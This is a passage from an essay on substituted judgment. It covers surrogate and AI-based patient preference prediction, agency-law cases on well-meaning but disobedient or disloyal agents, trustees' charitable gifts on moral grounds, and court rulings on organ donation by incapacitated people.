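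Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined the results of sixteen such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for the patients), with 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already discussed treatment.

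Some studies cast doubt on the finding about discussion. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviewed studies of conditions that affect the mind and found that surrogates had a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. In one of these studies, of fifty patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. In another, surrogates became more accurate after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher.

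Raw percentages can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time. In one scenario, 195 of 200 patients wanted a drug that dissolves blood clots, and their surrogates predicted correctly in 96% of cases. Someone who knew nothing about the patients and always guessed yes would have been right in 97.5%. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

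A measure called kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Across the four stroke scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. The surrogates mostly knew what patients in general want, but very little about how their own relative differed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, a claim the stroke results support better than the 68% average does.

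Patients' preferences can also change. The same article cites a review in which most people's preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A daughter who knew exactly what her father wanted in March could therefore be wrong about what he wants in November.

### Machines that predict

Since relatives seem to rely heavily on what most people want, a simple formula might predict a patient's wishes as well as they do. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a formula that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise.

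The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates given the same scenarios were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are higher than the earlier 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many of the scenarios gave no numerical chance of recovery, so the researchers had to sort the descriptions into hopeful and unhopeful ones. Even so, years of knowing someone gave surrogates no measurable advantage over one rule applied to everybody, which is a difficulty for substituted judgment.

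Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their characteristics, values and treatment preferences, and using the answers to predict what a similar patient would want. The first version built with machine learning appeared in 2025. It used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing, according to *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025).

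Its average accuracy was 70.6%, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Its developers judged it at least as accurate as typical human surrogates. But the human figures come from other studies with different patients and questions, so a lead of two or three points over the surrogates' 68% average is weak evidence that it predicts better.

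Earp and his colleagues propose training a language model on material by or about a particular patient, such as emails or medical records, to predict his choices from his own values rather than from his age and religion. They call this a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. They haven't yet completed and formally tested a prototype. They cite another study in which a model using interviews predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. That study didn't test decisions about feeding tubes.

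Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a system faces a dilemma. If a patient's emails contain good evidence about his treatment preferences, his family can read them. If the emails lack that evidence, the model will guess from what people like him usually want and present the guess convincingly as his own view. One possible reply is that the evidence may be scattered across ten thousand messages, and a model could combine weak clues that an exhausted relative would miss. But the family would then have trouble telling whether the model had found a pattern or made one up.

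Checking the answer is the harder problem. As Earp and colleagues acknowledge, a patient who has lost capacity can't confirm a prediction, and may die without regaining it. Even if the patient recovers, the illness may have changed them. Researchers can test a predictor on people who are still able to answer, which gives some idea of its accuracy. They can't test a prediction of what people would want if they were much wiser, because no such people are available to ask.

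### Prediction and permission

Even if a predictor were right 99% of the time, it could still seem wrong to treat its output as the patient's decision. If a man takes his neighbour's car because he correctly predicts that she would have lent it, he still doesn't have her permission. Dworkin made a similar point about political philosophy in 1973, when he wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

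*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that people ought to act on the answer. A better predictor helps answer the factual question but does not help establish the moral claim.

Defenders of substituted judgment can accept all this. When a patient is unconscious, nobody can get his permission, and doctors have to do something. The law gives a relative, guardian or judge authority to decide, and by predicting what he would have chosen, they can use it in a way that respects the kind of person he was. It would be strange to ignore good evidence that he hated hospitals merely because he hadn't signed anything.

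Surrogates seem to distinguish predicting a patient's preferences from making the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed twenty-six people with experience of deciding for someone else. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some also worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. The five who didn't want a predictor said they decided by the patient's best interests. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue that a predictor could help with best-interests decisions too.

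Patients may not want the most accurate decision-maker either. A patient might want his wife to decide, even knowing that a computer would guess his wishes correctly more often, because he trusts her or wants her to have some say in how his life ends. If so, a hospital that replaced her with the computer to follow his preferences would be ignoring his preference about who decides.

A person can also turn a prediction into permission by approving it in advance. Earp and his colleagues discuss a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that the predictor draft an advance directive while the person can still read it, correct its mistakes and sign it. If he later lost capacity, his doctors would be following a document that he had approved and the predictor had merely helped to write.

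This works only while he can still answer, and he may strike out what the model drafted. Suppose the model predicts from forty years of his letters that he would want every possible treatment, but he reads the draft and writes that he wants none. There might be good reasons to think he will regret this. His doctors could ask him to reconsider, but if he has capacity and keeps his answer, the directive should record what he wrote.

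## Whether good motives make disobedience loyal

A broker who ignores a client's order because he thinks he is helping her has disobeyed her. If a court also finds him disloyal, he may lose his pay on top of covering her losses, and he may lose it even if she made money. He would naturally reply that he gained nothing and acted only to help her.

The usual classification of an agent's duties helps the broker a little. In *Disloyal Agents*, DeMott (2007) separates duties of performance from duties of loyalty. Performance includes taking reasonable care, passing on important facts and acting only as the principal has authorised. Loyalty includes not taking secret benefits, not competing with the principal, not dealing with her on behalf of the other side, and not using her property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. The broker has broken a duty of performance, but none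 of the listed duties of loyalty is a duty to follow instructions.

But agents also have a general duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit. The broker thinks he did that, while the client may think he can't be loyal to her and overrule her at the same time.

### The land in California

In *Price v. Keyes* (1875), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dealt with disobedient agents who claimed to mean well. Price owned land in California, and in 1852 he signed a power of attorney that let Scott sell it. Scott and another agent, Keyes, sold the whole estate at once. Price said he had told Keyes to sell it only in parcels. He sued both agents for fraud, along with the buyers, whom he accused of conspiring to get the land cheaply.

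The jury cleared the buyers but found against the agents, Keyes and Scott. The agents had testified that they sold the land whole because of urgent circumstances that nobody knew about when Price gave his instruction, and that they were trying to spare him a forced sale on worse terms.

Judge Andrews wrote that departing from an instruction isn't fraud in itself. Agents often exceed their authority for what they think is the principal's good, and they "take the risk" of having to cover his loss if he doesn't ratify the act. A jury may treat the disobedience as evidence of fraud, but Price couldn't win a fraud case by proving disobedience alone.

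Andrews also considered the opposite case, in which agents do the right thing for a bad reason. The trial judge had told the jury that Keyes and Scott would be liable if they sold the land to get their commission, even if they believed the sale was best for Price. Andrews disagreed. If the sale was authorised and they reasonably thought it was in Price's interest, they had a duty to make it, and a "low and inferior" motive didn't make it fraud. The court ordered a new trial.

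In Andrews's view, a good motive could clear the agents of fraud but couldn't authorise a sale that Price had forbidden, so they would still owe him for any loss. Clearing them of fraud doesn't establish that they were loyal, because an agent can be disloyal without committing fraud. Ten years later, New York judges addressed the question of loyalty more directly in two cases about pay.

### The farm servant and the timber broker

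John Turner worked on William Kouwenhoven's farm for a year at $20 a month, plus $1 for each load of produce he took to market. He took 201 loads. At the end of the year he was still owed $431, but Kouwenhoven claimed that Turner had kept some of the money from the sales. Kouwenhoven's lawyer asked the trial judge to tell the jury that if Turner had kept any of it without permission, he could recover nothing. The judge refused, and the jury awarded Turner the full amount.

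In *Turner v. Kouwenhoven* (1885), Judge Miller upheld the award. He said that a servant who has worked his full term loses all his wages only for misconduct that "substantially violates the contract of service", such as flagrant and continuing dishonesty. A servant who failed to hand over some money might have done so through "mistake, misapprehension or neglect". In that case the master could deduct the missing money but had to pay the rest.

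The same court was less forgiving a year later. James Murray, a timber broker, learned that a shipping company was about to build a pier and would need many piles. He visited the timber dealers of New York and Brooklyn, and each promised him 25 cents a pile if he secured the sale. He didn't tell them who the buyer was, that they would have to bid for the contract, or that he had made the same arrangement with their competitors. The dealers who won the contract refused to pay him.

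In *Murray v. Beard* (1886), the judges of the New York Court of Appeals agreed that the agent should get nothing, because he had given nothing in return for the dealers' promise and because any valuable help would have required him to betray one employer to assist another. They said that an agent forfeits his pay if he "acts adversely to his employer in any part of the transaction", or hides an interest that would naturally influence him.

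These two cases are the source of New York's faithless-servant doctrine, under which disloyal employees and other agents forfeit their pay. The Turner test requires substantial disloyalty, while under the Murray test any breach of loyalty or good faith may be enough. New York's courts have never explained which test applies when.

An agent who fails either test can't keep his pay by proving that the employer benefited. In *Feiger v. Iral Jewelry, Ltd* (1977), the New York Court of Appeals confirmed that it makes no difference whether the agent's work was useful or whether the employer can prove a loss.

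Feiger himself won, though. A dissenting judge in the New York Appellate Division's *Feiger v Iral Jewelry Ltd* (1976) described him as the firm's only nationwide salesman of gold jewellery. While he still worked there, he planned a competing business and took the first steps towards it. The Court of Appeals held that he hadn't been unfaithful, because the trial court had found that he never worked less hard for the firm or misused its secrets.

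Feiger was acting in his own interest, and his employer would presumably have hated his plans. The judges cleared him because of his conduct at work. His case doesn't strictly rule out that good motives can make someone loyal, but they are clearly not the main thing a court looks for.

### Four million dollars and thirty-one million dollars

Rohit Phansalkar was an investment banker at Andersen Weinroth, a small merchant bank, and sat on the boards of companies it did business with. Under the bank's rules, any pay he received as a director belonged to the bank, which had no other income it could rely on from year to year. From October 1999 he received options to buy 75,000 shares in two companies, some shares in a related company, and $3,000 in fees. He reported none of this. When another company offered the bank a seat on its board, he turned the offer down without telling his colleagues.

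The bank's two owners wanted him to stay, so they sold him 637,902 of their own shares in a hydrogen-fuel company for $60,000. He left anyway in June 2000. They took the shares back, and he sued. The trial judge found that he had been disloyal in other deals but not in anything involving the hydrogen-fuel company, and awarded him $4,417,655.40.

In *Phansalkar v. Andersen Weinroth & Co* (2003), the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers New York, reversed the award. It had to predict what New York's highest court would decide. It held that Phansalkar had forfeited all the compensation the bank had given him since 15 October 1999, the day he received the first options he failed to report. That included the shares, although he could claim back the $60,000 he had paid for them.

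The court recognised one exception, which lets an agent keep his pay for tasks he did loyally if the contract set a separate price for each task and his disloyalty didn't affect the loyal ones. In an earlier case, an adviser who had misstated a $29,000 expense on one leasing deal lost his whole $900,000 fee for that deal but kept his fees for some forty others. Phansalkar couldn't use this exception because his salary and other benefits were for his work in general.

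He also argued that he had never intended to defraud anyone. The trial judge had accepted this, partly because a colleague knew about one set of options and the minutes that mentioned them were in an unlocked filing cabinet. The Second Circuit replied that New York law doesn't require an intention to defraud. But the judges also thought he had known what he was withholding and had meant to keep at least some of it, so he doesn't seem to have broken the rules for the bank's sake.

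Joseph Skowron had even less of an excuse. He managed hedge-fund investments at Morgan Stanley, which paid him about $31 million while he was conspiring to commit insider trading. In 2011 he pleaded guilty to the conspiracy and admitted lying about it under oath to the financial regulator.

In *Morgan Stanley v. Skowron* (2013), Judge Shira Scheindlin ordered Skowron to forfeit all the pay at issue, minus what he already owed the bank from the criminal case. Scheindlin had also written the more lenient ruling that the appeal court reversed in Phansalkar's case. Skowron pointed out that he had admitted to only one instance of insider trading. Scheindlin answered that he had covered it up for years and that it violated a central duty of a portfolio manager.

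Smaller employers have used the doctrine too. An arbitrator found that a legal recruiter had stolen trade secrets and shared confidential job postings with her firm's competitors. She had to repay more than four years' salary and commissions, totaling $1.77 million, and pay over $900,000 in legal fees and costs. A New York appeal court upheld the award in 2018, according to the law firm THSH's *A New York Appellate Court’s Recent Decision Reminds Us*.

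### Would a sincere agent lose his pay?

Everyone who lost money in these cases was serving himself or a competitor, so the cases don't directly answer the question about the broker who disobeys his client for her own good.

He could rely on Miller's remark about mistakes. In a 2023 case, Ray Aley managed restaurants for his father-in-law's companies and also had some of his own. While trying to sell his own, he accidentally emailed the companies' financial information to the potential buyer. The judge found no dishonesty and refused to make him forfeit his pay. The legal blog New York Business Divorce takes this to mean that a mere mistake doesn't justify forfeiture, even if it technically breaches a duty.

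But the broker's mistake, if he made one, is different from Aley's. Aley didn't mean to send the information, whereas the broker knew what his client had told him and decided to do something else. An agent who does that is disobeying on purpose, even if he is completely sincere.

This matters because, under the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Agency as the Second Circuit quoted it, agents who breach their contracts "wilfully and deliberately" lose pay, sometimes even for work they did properly. New York judges have also said that agents may not act "in any manner inconsistent" with their agency, which could cover almost any disobedience. DeMott observes that courts usually require a deliberate breach before they order forfeiture, and often a "wilful" or "egregious" one. The broker's breach was deliberate, but it would be harder to call it egregious if he did it once, told his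 client immediately and gained nothing.

Repeated disobedience would weaken his position. If he ignored her orders every week for a year, always because he thought he knew better, she would not have received the service she paid for. A court could reasonably find that this substantially violated the contract, even under Turner's more lenient test.

The best argument for forfeiture without proof of loss applies only partly to an agent who disobeys with good motives. DeMott imagines two investment managers. One secretly borrows from a client's account for his own purposes and returns the money with interest before the client is due to see the figures. The other never borrows from the account. Most people would hire the second manager even if the final balances were the same, because the first took a risk with the client's money that the client hadn't agreed to.

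The sincere broker and the secret borrower both take risks their clients haven't agreed to. The borrower profits whenever nothing goes wrong, so he might well do it again if he only had to pay for losses the client could prove. The sincere broker gains nothing, so he lacks that temptation, and he already has to pay if his idea turns out badly. Forfeiture might make him more cautious, though if he is certain he is right, he may not expect to be punished at all.

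Some courts could treat him leniently. DeMott cites decisions that let a disloyal agent keep some pay if his work was worth more than the damage he did. In one Illinois case, a bank employee who had pleaded guilty to fraud lost only $22,360 in bonuses, out of about half a million dollars in pay and benefits over nine years. Federal courts have considered whether a lawyer's misconduct was wilful, how valuable the lawyer's work was and how much the misconduct harmed the client, according to New York Legal Ethics' *What Do You Mean, I Don’t Get Paid?*.

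New York's courts have generally been stricter. In *Soam Corp v Trane Co* (1994), a disloyal agent argued that forfeiture was an "unconscionable penalty", and the court rejected the argument. But forfeiture still requires disloyalty, and one honest act of disobedience probably isn't enough to prove that.

### Keeping it secret

The sincere broker's case gets much worse if he hides what he did. In *Merrill Lynch v. Cheng* (1990), a stockbroker ignored a customer's instructions and bought too many options for the customer's account. By the time he told the customer, the options had fallen in value and the account was in debt. He said his firm still expected the investment to do well, and the customer could either sell the options or send more money.

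The customer could also have rejected the purchases, since he had never authorised them, and the court held that the broker had a duty to tell him so. The broker may honestly have believed in the investment, but he left the customer with only two choices, both of which accepted the broker's decision.

An agent who disobeys for his principal's good is especially tempted to keep quiet, because the principal may undo the good he thinks he has done. His silence is hard to excuse because it prevents her from responding. If a client doesn't know that her broker made a purchase against her instructions, she can't reject it, sue him, find another broker or give him new instructions.

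In *Item Software v. Fassihi* (2004), Fassihi, a software distributor's sales director, had tried to win its main supplier for a company of his own. The English Court of Appeal held that he breached his duty of loyalty a second time by not telling his employer. Without a duty to disclose, the employer would have had to pay for an investigation, and could have enforced its rights only if it happened to find out. Fassihi wasn't trying to help his employer, but an employer has just as much trouble discovering what a well-meaning employee has done.

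Courts disagree about how far the duty to confess goes. In 1932 the House of Lords let employees keep their severance agreements even though they hadn't disclosed secret profits they had made earlier. New York's highest court suggested in 1978 that such silence would allow a company to cancel the agreement. DeMott suggests that the English judges may have assumed an employer would ask before paying someone to leave, while the New York judges thought the employer was entitled to expect loyalty without asking.

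### Deals that need consent

Good intentions also don't excuse an agent who has a personal stake in the matter and hasn't told the principal. In *Nocton v. Lord Ashburton* (1914), a solicitor encouraged his client to give up a claim on some land that secured a debt. The solicitor said the result would be "very satisfactory", although he knew that the remaining security wouldn't cover what the client was owed. He had his own claim on the same land, and it gained priority when the client gave up his. Then the developer who owed the debt defaulted. DeMott notes that the court found no conscious intention to defraud, but it still made the solicitor pay for the client's loss.

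An agent can be disloyal even when its interests seem to match the principal's. In an example from the American Law Institute, the owner of a racehorse called Grace pays a jockey $500 to ride her. A gambler who has bet on Grace promises the jockey another $5,000 if she wins, and neither of them tells the owner. Grace wins, as the owner wanted, but the jockey has still been disloyal.

DeMott explains that the owner might also have wanted to save the horse's strength for later races. The promise gave the jockey a reason to ride the horse harder and to interpret the owner's instructions as allowing it. Only the owner can decide how much a victory is worth to her, and she can't take account of a payment she doesn't know about. The commission in *Price v. Keyes* was different because it was an ordinary part of the agents' job, and Price could expect it to influence them.

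The jockey could have told the owner about the gambler's offer and asked for her permission. Section 8.03 of the third Restatement likewise forbids an agent to buy his own principal's house unless she gives informed consent under section 8.06. If he instead buys it through a cousin because he thinks she would be too proud to accept his help, he is disloyal even if he pays a generous price.

### Doing good to somebody else

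A selfless agent may want to help people other than the principal. Suppose a broker secretly gives $10,000 of a client's money to flood victims, who need it far more than she does. He keeps nothing, but he has still breached a duty of loyalty, section 8.05's rule on the use of a principal's property. His motive was good, but it wasn't concern for his client. He has also cost her money, unlike an agent who picks the charitable buyer when two offers are equal.

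He might say he did it for her, because she would be happier if she were more generous and will thank him one day. If this made the gift loyal, section 8.05 would rule out very few gifts, because an agent could describe almost any gift as good for the principal's character. The money still went to people she hadn't chosen to help. If she had also told him not to give any away, he would be putting his own view of what is good for her above her stated decision about her own property.

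His sincerity could still matter. A judge would probably think worse of him if he had spent the money on a car, and might take that into account when deciding on punitive damages or, where the law allows it, how much pay he should lose. But he would have trouble persuading the judge that he had merely disobeyed.

An agent can also end up serving a third party without stealing anything. In *Hilton v. Barker Booth & Eastwood* (2005), a firm of solicitors acted for both the seller and the buyer of a site. The firm knew that the buyer had recently been in prison for fraud, and it had lent him the entire deposit, but it told the seller neither fact. The firm had its loan to protect, but DeMott points out that acting for both clients would have been a problem even without the loan. The firm couldn't warn the seller without betraying the buyer. A solicitor who wished both clients well would have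 faced the same difficulty, and should normally have refused to act for both.

### What the principal can recover

When an agent has been disloyal, the principal can often claim several remedies. In *Tarnowski v. Resop* (1952), a man hired an agent to investigate a business he was thinking of buying. The agent took a secret commission from the sellers, inspected the business only superficially and gave his client false information. The client bought it, discovered the truth and won his money back from the sellers. He then sued the agent and recovered the secret commission and his remaining losses, including the cost of suing the sellers.

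Disloyalty can make losses easier to recover too. The principal needs to prove only that the misconduct was a substantial factor in the loss, not that the loss wouldn't have happened without it. Some American courts also award punitive damages for especially bad behaviour.

A principal's contract with her agent may require her to give him notice or a chance to fix a breach before she dismisses him. These terms protect him less if the breach cannot be repaired. An Iowa court let a hotel's owner dismiss its manager without such a chance because he had made a series of deals for his own benefit, and the owner could no longer trust him to run the hotel honestly. By contrast, an honest agent who has bought the wrong shares can often sell them and make up the difference.

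In American law, the likely consequences are roughly as follows. New York is stricter than many other states about pay.

| What the agent did | Damages | Profits | Pay | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeyed for the principal's good and told her promptly | Pays for her loss, unless she ratifies the act or an emergency rule protects him | Hands over any gain from the unauthorised deal | Probably keeps it after one honest act, but may lose it for serious or repeated defiance | She can end his authority at once, though the contract may entitle him to notice or a chance to put things right |
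| Disobeyed and concealed it | Pays for her loss, including any she could have avoided if he had told her | Hands over any gain | Risks losing it from the time he became disloyal | She has a stronger case for dismissing him without notice |
| Knowingly used her property or power to help a third party | Pays for her loss, even if he gained nothing | Accounts for the use of her property and for any benefit he received | Risks losing it, even if he meant well | She can probably dismiss him without notice if the breach is serious |
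| Served himself without her informed consent | Pays for her loss and, in bad cases, punitive damages | Hands over his secret profit, even if she lost nothing | In New York, usually loses all of it from his first disloyal act, unless his contract priced each task separately | She can usually dismiss him without a chance to put things right if the breach is serious |

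## Whether a fiduciary may sacrifice a person's interests on moral grounds

A broker who secretly gives a client's money to flood victims is disloyal, even if he thinks generosity would be good for her. English judges have sometimes let trustees make gifts to charity from a beneficiary's share, which looks similar. Many trusts allow the trustees to spend capital for a beneficiary's benefit, and the courts accept that such a gift can benefit the beneficiary.

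Suppose Martin feels obliged to give £10,000 to the hospital that treated his mother. If his trustees give the money from his trust fund, he keeps £10,000 of his own that he would otherwise have spent, so he is better off in the ordinary sense. If he feels no such obligation, the gift only makes the fund smaller.

### One-seventh of a fortune

Judges first accepted this argument for fairly small sums. Le Poidevin's *Charity ends at home* cites a 1901 case about a young squire whose neighbours expected him to support local causes, and whose trustees could properly pay for that support.

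The son of the businessman Charles Clore wanted to give much more. He was twenty-one and would receive the capital of a large trust fund at thirty. If he died before then, it would go to his children, or to his sister and her family if he had none. He asked the trustees to give about a seventh of the fund to his father's charitable foundation.

In *Re Clore's Settlement Trusts* (1966), Mr Justice Pennycuick held that the trustees could give money from the son's trust to charity. The payment had to improve the son's "material situation", but relieving him of a moral obligation could do that. Pennycuick thought it too narrow to argue that the son would gain materially only if he was under so much pressure to donate that refusing would harm him. A rich man could reasonably feel that he ought to give to charity, and if the trust didn't pay, he would have to make any donation himself.

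The son himself had to recognise the obligation, so the trustees couldn't, in Le Poidevin's words, pay the capital away "over his head". The amount also had to suit his position, the size of the fund and his other resources. The trustees had power to pay out up to two-thirds of the fund, but Pennycuick doubted that they could give all of that to charity. He declined to say where the limit was.

The argument has a gap, because the words "if at all" allow that the son might never have given that much of his own money. In that case, the trustees haven't saved him any money by giving it for him.

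### A priest's wife who wanted to give more

That gap mattered in *X v A and others* (2005). An Anglican priest had set up the trust, and he and his wife gave much of what they had to charity. The wife was entitled to the trust's income for life, and the trustees could also use capital for her benefit. The rest would go to her children and later descendants. She asked the trustees to release about three-quarters of the fund, mainly for a charity she and her husband supported. The couple felt they had enough to live on and ought to use their wealth for other people. Two of their children were unhappy about the request.

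Mr Justice Hart refused, although he accepted that the wife sincerely felt the obligation. His reasons appear in a later judgment by Matthews (2026), in *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn*. The proposed gift was larger than everything she could have given from her own free resources, so the trustees couldn't be sparing her that expense. Hart also had no reason to think the gift would satisfy her conscience, because her moral views applied just as much to whatever money she had left.

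As Le Poidevin points out, this has the odd consequence that the more a beneficiary feels she ought to give, the less her trustees can do about it. A moderately charitable person may feel that a seventh of the fund is enough, but someone who thinks she should give away nearly everything will still feel obliged to give more after the trustees have paid.

Hart relied partly on *Re Hampden's Settlement Trusts* (1977), in which trustees had provided for a rich man's children. The judge thought this benefited the father by relieving him of a considerable responsibility, but said that if the father had had no money, providing about half a million pounds for his children couldn't realistically have benefited him.

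That seems wrong as a general claim about fathers. In *Re Halsted* (1937), the judge let trustees provide for a man's wife and child because he couldn't afford to. The judge thought most people would be very anxious if they had a family and nothing to leave them, and that relieving this anxiety was a benefit. By that reasoning, a person could also benefit when trustees meet a charitable obligation that she couldn't have met alone.

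Hart also had difficulty deciding which moral obligations are real. Counsel asked how a court could judge this except by the beneficiary's own views. Hart admitted the danger of being "cast adrift in an open sea" and didn't think the Bible, Bentham, Kant or the Koran could settle the question. He looked to earlier cases and generally accepted norms about family wealth, and found nothing to support an obligation of this size.

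The children's interests are a better reason for his decision. The wife had a right to the income, but most of the capital would eventually have gone to them and their descendants. She was free to give away her own money, but this gift would have satisfied her conscience largely at their expense.

### Seventy-five million pounds

In 2021 the Royal Court of Jersey declined to follow *X v A*. According to WTLR's *Re May Trust* (2022), a law report of the case, the May Trust held about £150 million. Its trustee wanted to give £75 million to the main beneficiary so that he could pass it on to a charitable foundation where he and his wife were trustees.

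The trustee could have paid the foundation directly, tax-free, but the beneficiary asked for the money to go through him so that he would owe British tax on part of it. The foundation would receive 75% of the money, and the government would keep about £18.75 million. The adults in the family believed that paying tax would do some wider good.

Carey Olsen's *Jersey Royal Court judgment* explains why the court rejected the English approach. Wealthy families often keep most of their assets in offshore trusts, for privacy, lower taxes or protection from claims, but they can still feel obliged to give from that wealth. It would therefore be strange to measure the obligation by what a person holds in their own name.

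Under the Jersey test, the trustee must find that the payment would objectively benefit the beneficiary, taking the beneficiary's own views into account. The beneficiary must also recognise the moral obligation, but doesn't have to show that he would otherwise have met it from his own money. Trusts and Estates' *Please, Sir, May I pay more tax?* describes the obligation as valid as long as the beneficiary recognised it, but the benefit must still be objective. The judges thought that earlier decisions had concentrated too much on financial benefit, according to DQ's *In the Matter of the May Trust*.

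The case was easy in some ways. The foundation was a beneficiary, so the trustee wasn't diverting money to an outsider. The trust had already given more than £8 million to charity and no more than £100,000 to the family. All the adult beneficiaries supported the plan, and the trustee expected about £50 million to remain after this and other planned payments. Nobody in the case was in the position of the priest's two unhappy children.

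Jersey's rule makes more sense than Hart's as an account of what benefits the beneficiary, because his conscience doesn't depend on which bank account holds the money. But Hart's rule gives other family members some protection against a very generous relative, whereas a Jersey court has to protect them by asking whether the payment is reasonable in size.

### The second son at Longleat

The English courts considered moral benefit again in May 2026, in a case about the Marquess of Bath's family trusts at Longleat. Lord Bath and his wife have two sons, John and Henry. Both are genetically theirs, but an American surrogate gave birth to Henry. The trust deeds use words such as "son" in their pre-1970 legal sense, so Henry might not count as a son. The trustees had a power to benefit Lord Bath, and they wanted to use it to let him add Henry and Henry's descendants to the people who could receive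 money.

The barrister for the relatives who might lose argued that Lord Bath would gain nothing, because any money would go to Henry, probably after his father's death. The trustees were therefore really using the power for someone the trust had left out. Matthews disagreed and approved the plan, finding that including Henry would itself benefit his father. Lord Bath would probably have to spend less of his own money on Henry. He would also know that both sons could benefit, and would avoid an inequality that might damage their relationship as they grew up.

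Matthews also said that discharging a beneficiary's moral obligation can benefit him even if he doesn't or can't recognise it, although the benefit is then harder to establish. This is a looser test than the one in *Clore*. But Lord Bath did recognise an obligation to Henry, so the remark didn't affect the decision, and it remains unclear what sort of payment would qualify if the beneficiary felt no obligation.

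An earlier Jersey case, *Re Esteem Settlement*, suggests that such payments would be rare. Sheikh Fahad had embezzled from his employer, which won a judgment against him for about $687 million. Before the embezzlement he had put money into a trust for himself and his immediate family, which by then held about $18 million. The employer wanted all of it, arguing that the payment would benefit the sheikh by reducing his debt and making him "confront his dishonesty".

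The Jersey courts refused to let a trust fund be used to repay the victim of a beneficiary's theft, although few moral obligations are clearer than a thief's obligation to repay his victim. The fund would have covered less than 3% of the debt, which was too little to make any real difference to the beneficiary, and the courts didn't accept that moral improvement would make him better off in the relevant sense. The appeal judges agreed that trustees may sometimes pay a beneficiary's debts without his consent, but only if the trustees consider it good for him.

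### Asking for a kidney

Sheikh Fahad could have decided for himself to repay the money, but families have also asked courts to approve sacrifices by people who can't make such decisions. Some were much more personal than a payment from a trust.

Tommy Strunk, twenty-eight, was dying of kidney disease. Doctors tested his parents and several other relatives, but the only suitable donor was his brother Jerry. Jerry was twenty-seven, had a mental age of about six and lived in a state institution. Their mother asked a Kentucky court to let surgeons take one of Jerry's kidneys.

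In *Strunk v. Strunk* (Osborne, 1969), the court voted four to three to allow a kidney to be taken from a man who lacked capacity and given to his brother. Osborne's opinion discussed substituted judgment and cited an 1840 case in which the Lord Chancellor granted an old servant a pension from the estate of an earl who had lost capacity. There was no evidence the earl had wanted this, but the Lord Chancellor felt sure he would have approved.

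But Osborne based his decision on a finding that the operation was in Jerry's best interests. Jerry depended heavily on Tommy, asked constantly when he would visit, and would have no close family left once their parents died. A psychiatrist thought that Tommy's death would be extremely traumatic for Jerry. By comparison, the operation seemed fairly safe. One estimate put the immediate risk to a healthy donor at about 0.05%.

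Judge Steinfeld, dissenting, doubted that someone with a six-year-old's understanding would suffer so much from losing a brother. He also noted that doctors could use a less compatible donor or a kidney from a dead person, though with a lower chance of success. He wanted conclusive proof that Jerry would benefit significantly before anyone removed an organ.

Six years later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused a similar request. Richard Pescinski, thirty-nine, had been in hospital with severe schizophrenia since 1958. His sister Elaine, a mother of six, needed a kidney. Another sister, who was Richard's guardian, asked the court to approve the transplant, but the guardian ad litem, who represented Richard in the case, opposed it.

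The trial judge thought it "inescapable" that Richard would have agreed if he had been able to decide. *In Re Guardianship of Pescinski* (Wilkie, 1975) held that this wasn't enough, because Richard hadn't consented and nobody had shown that losing a kidney would benefit him. The court declined to adopt substituted judgment. In 1981 it explained that it had meant only that judges shouldn't approve this operation, not that they could never approve one like it.

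Justice Day dissented. He called the benefit to Jerry Strunk "pretty thin soup" on which to decide whether someone else should live. He thought Richard would benefit too, because if Richard ever recovered, he would be happy to learn that his kidney had saved his sister. In his view, the majority had left Richard "forever excluded from doing the decent thing". He wanted a court to assume the goodness of Richard's nature, as long as Elaine would otherwise die, there was no other practical donor and the risk to Richard was minimal.

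Day was right that always treating a disabled man as a receiver and never as a giver is a little insulting. But he credited Richard with a virtue on very little evidence, and Richard would have lost a kidney as a result. Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate people's wishes similarly assumes that the extrapolated wishes would be better ones.

Richard's brother Ralph shows why the assumption is risky. Ralph, a competent adult, declined to donate. He had ten children, some health problems and a dairy farm that nobody else could take over, and a doctor had told him to put his own family first. Those were good reasons, and Richard might not have shared them. But no one proposed taking Ralph's kidney on the ground that he would have offered it if he were more self-sacrificing.

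### The twins who had met their brother twice

In *Curran v. Bosze* (1990), the Illinois Supreme Court considered a smaller sacrifice. Jean Pierre Bosze was twelve and had leukaemia. His father wanted to have the boy's half-siblings, three-and-a-half-year-old twins, tested as possible bone marrow donors. The twins lived with their mother, who refused.

The twins would have had a general anaesthetic, which carried about a one in 10,000 chance of a life-threatening complication. One doctor said he would have to puncture the bone about a hundred times. He put Jean Pierre's chance of survival at no more than 5% even if a twin matched. Jean Pierre's own doctor thought it might be about 40% if chemotherapy first brought the disease under control.

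The father argued that the twins would consent if they were old enough. The court replied that they were too young to have any values from which to infer whether they would consent, so it could not apply substituted judgment. It asked instead whether donating would be in their best interests.

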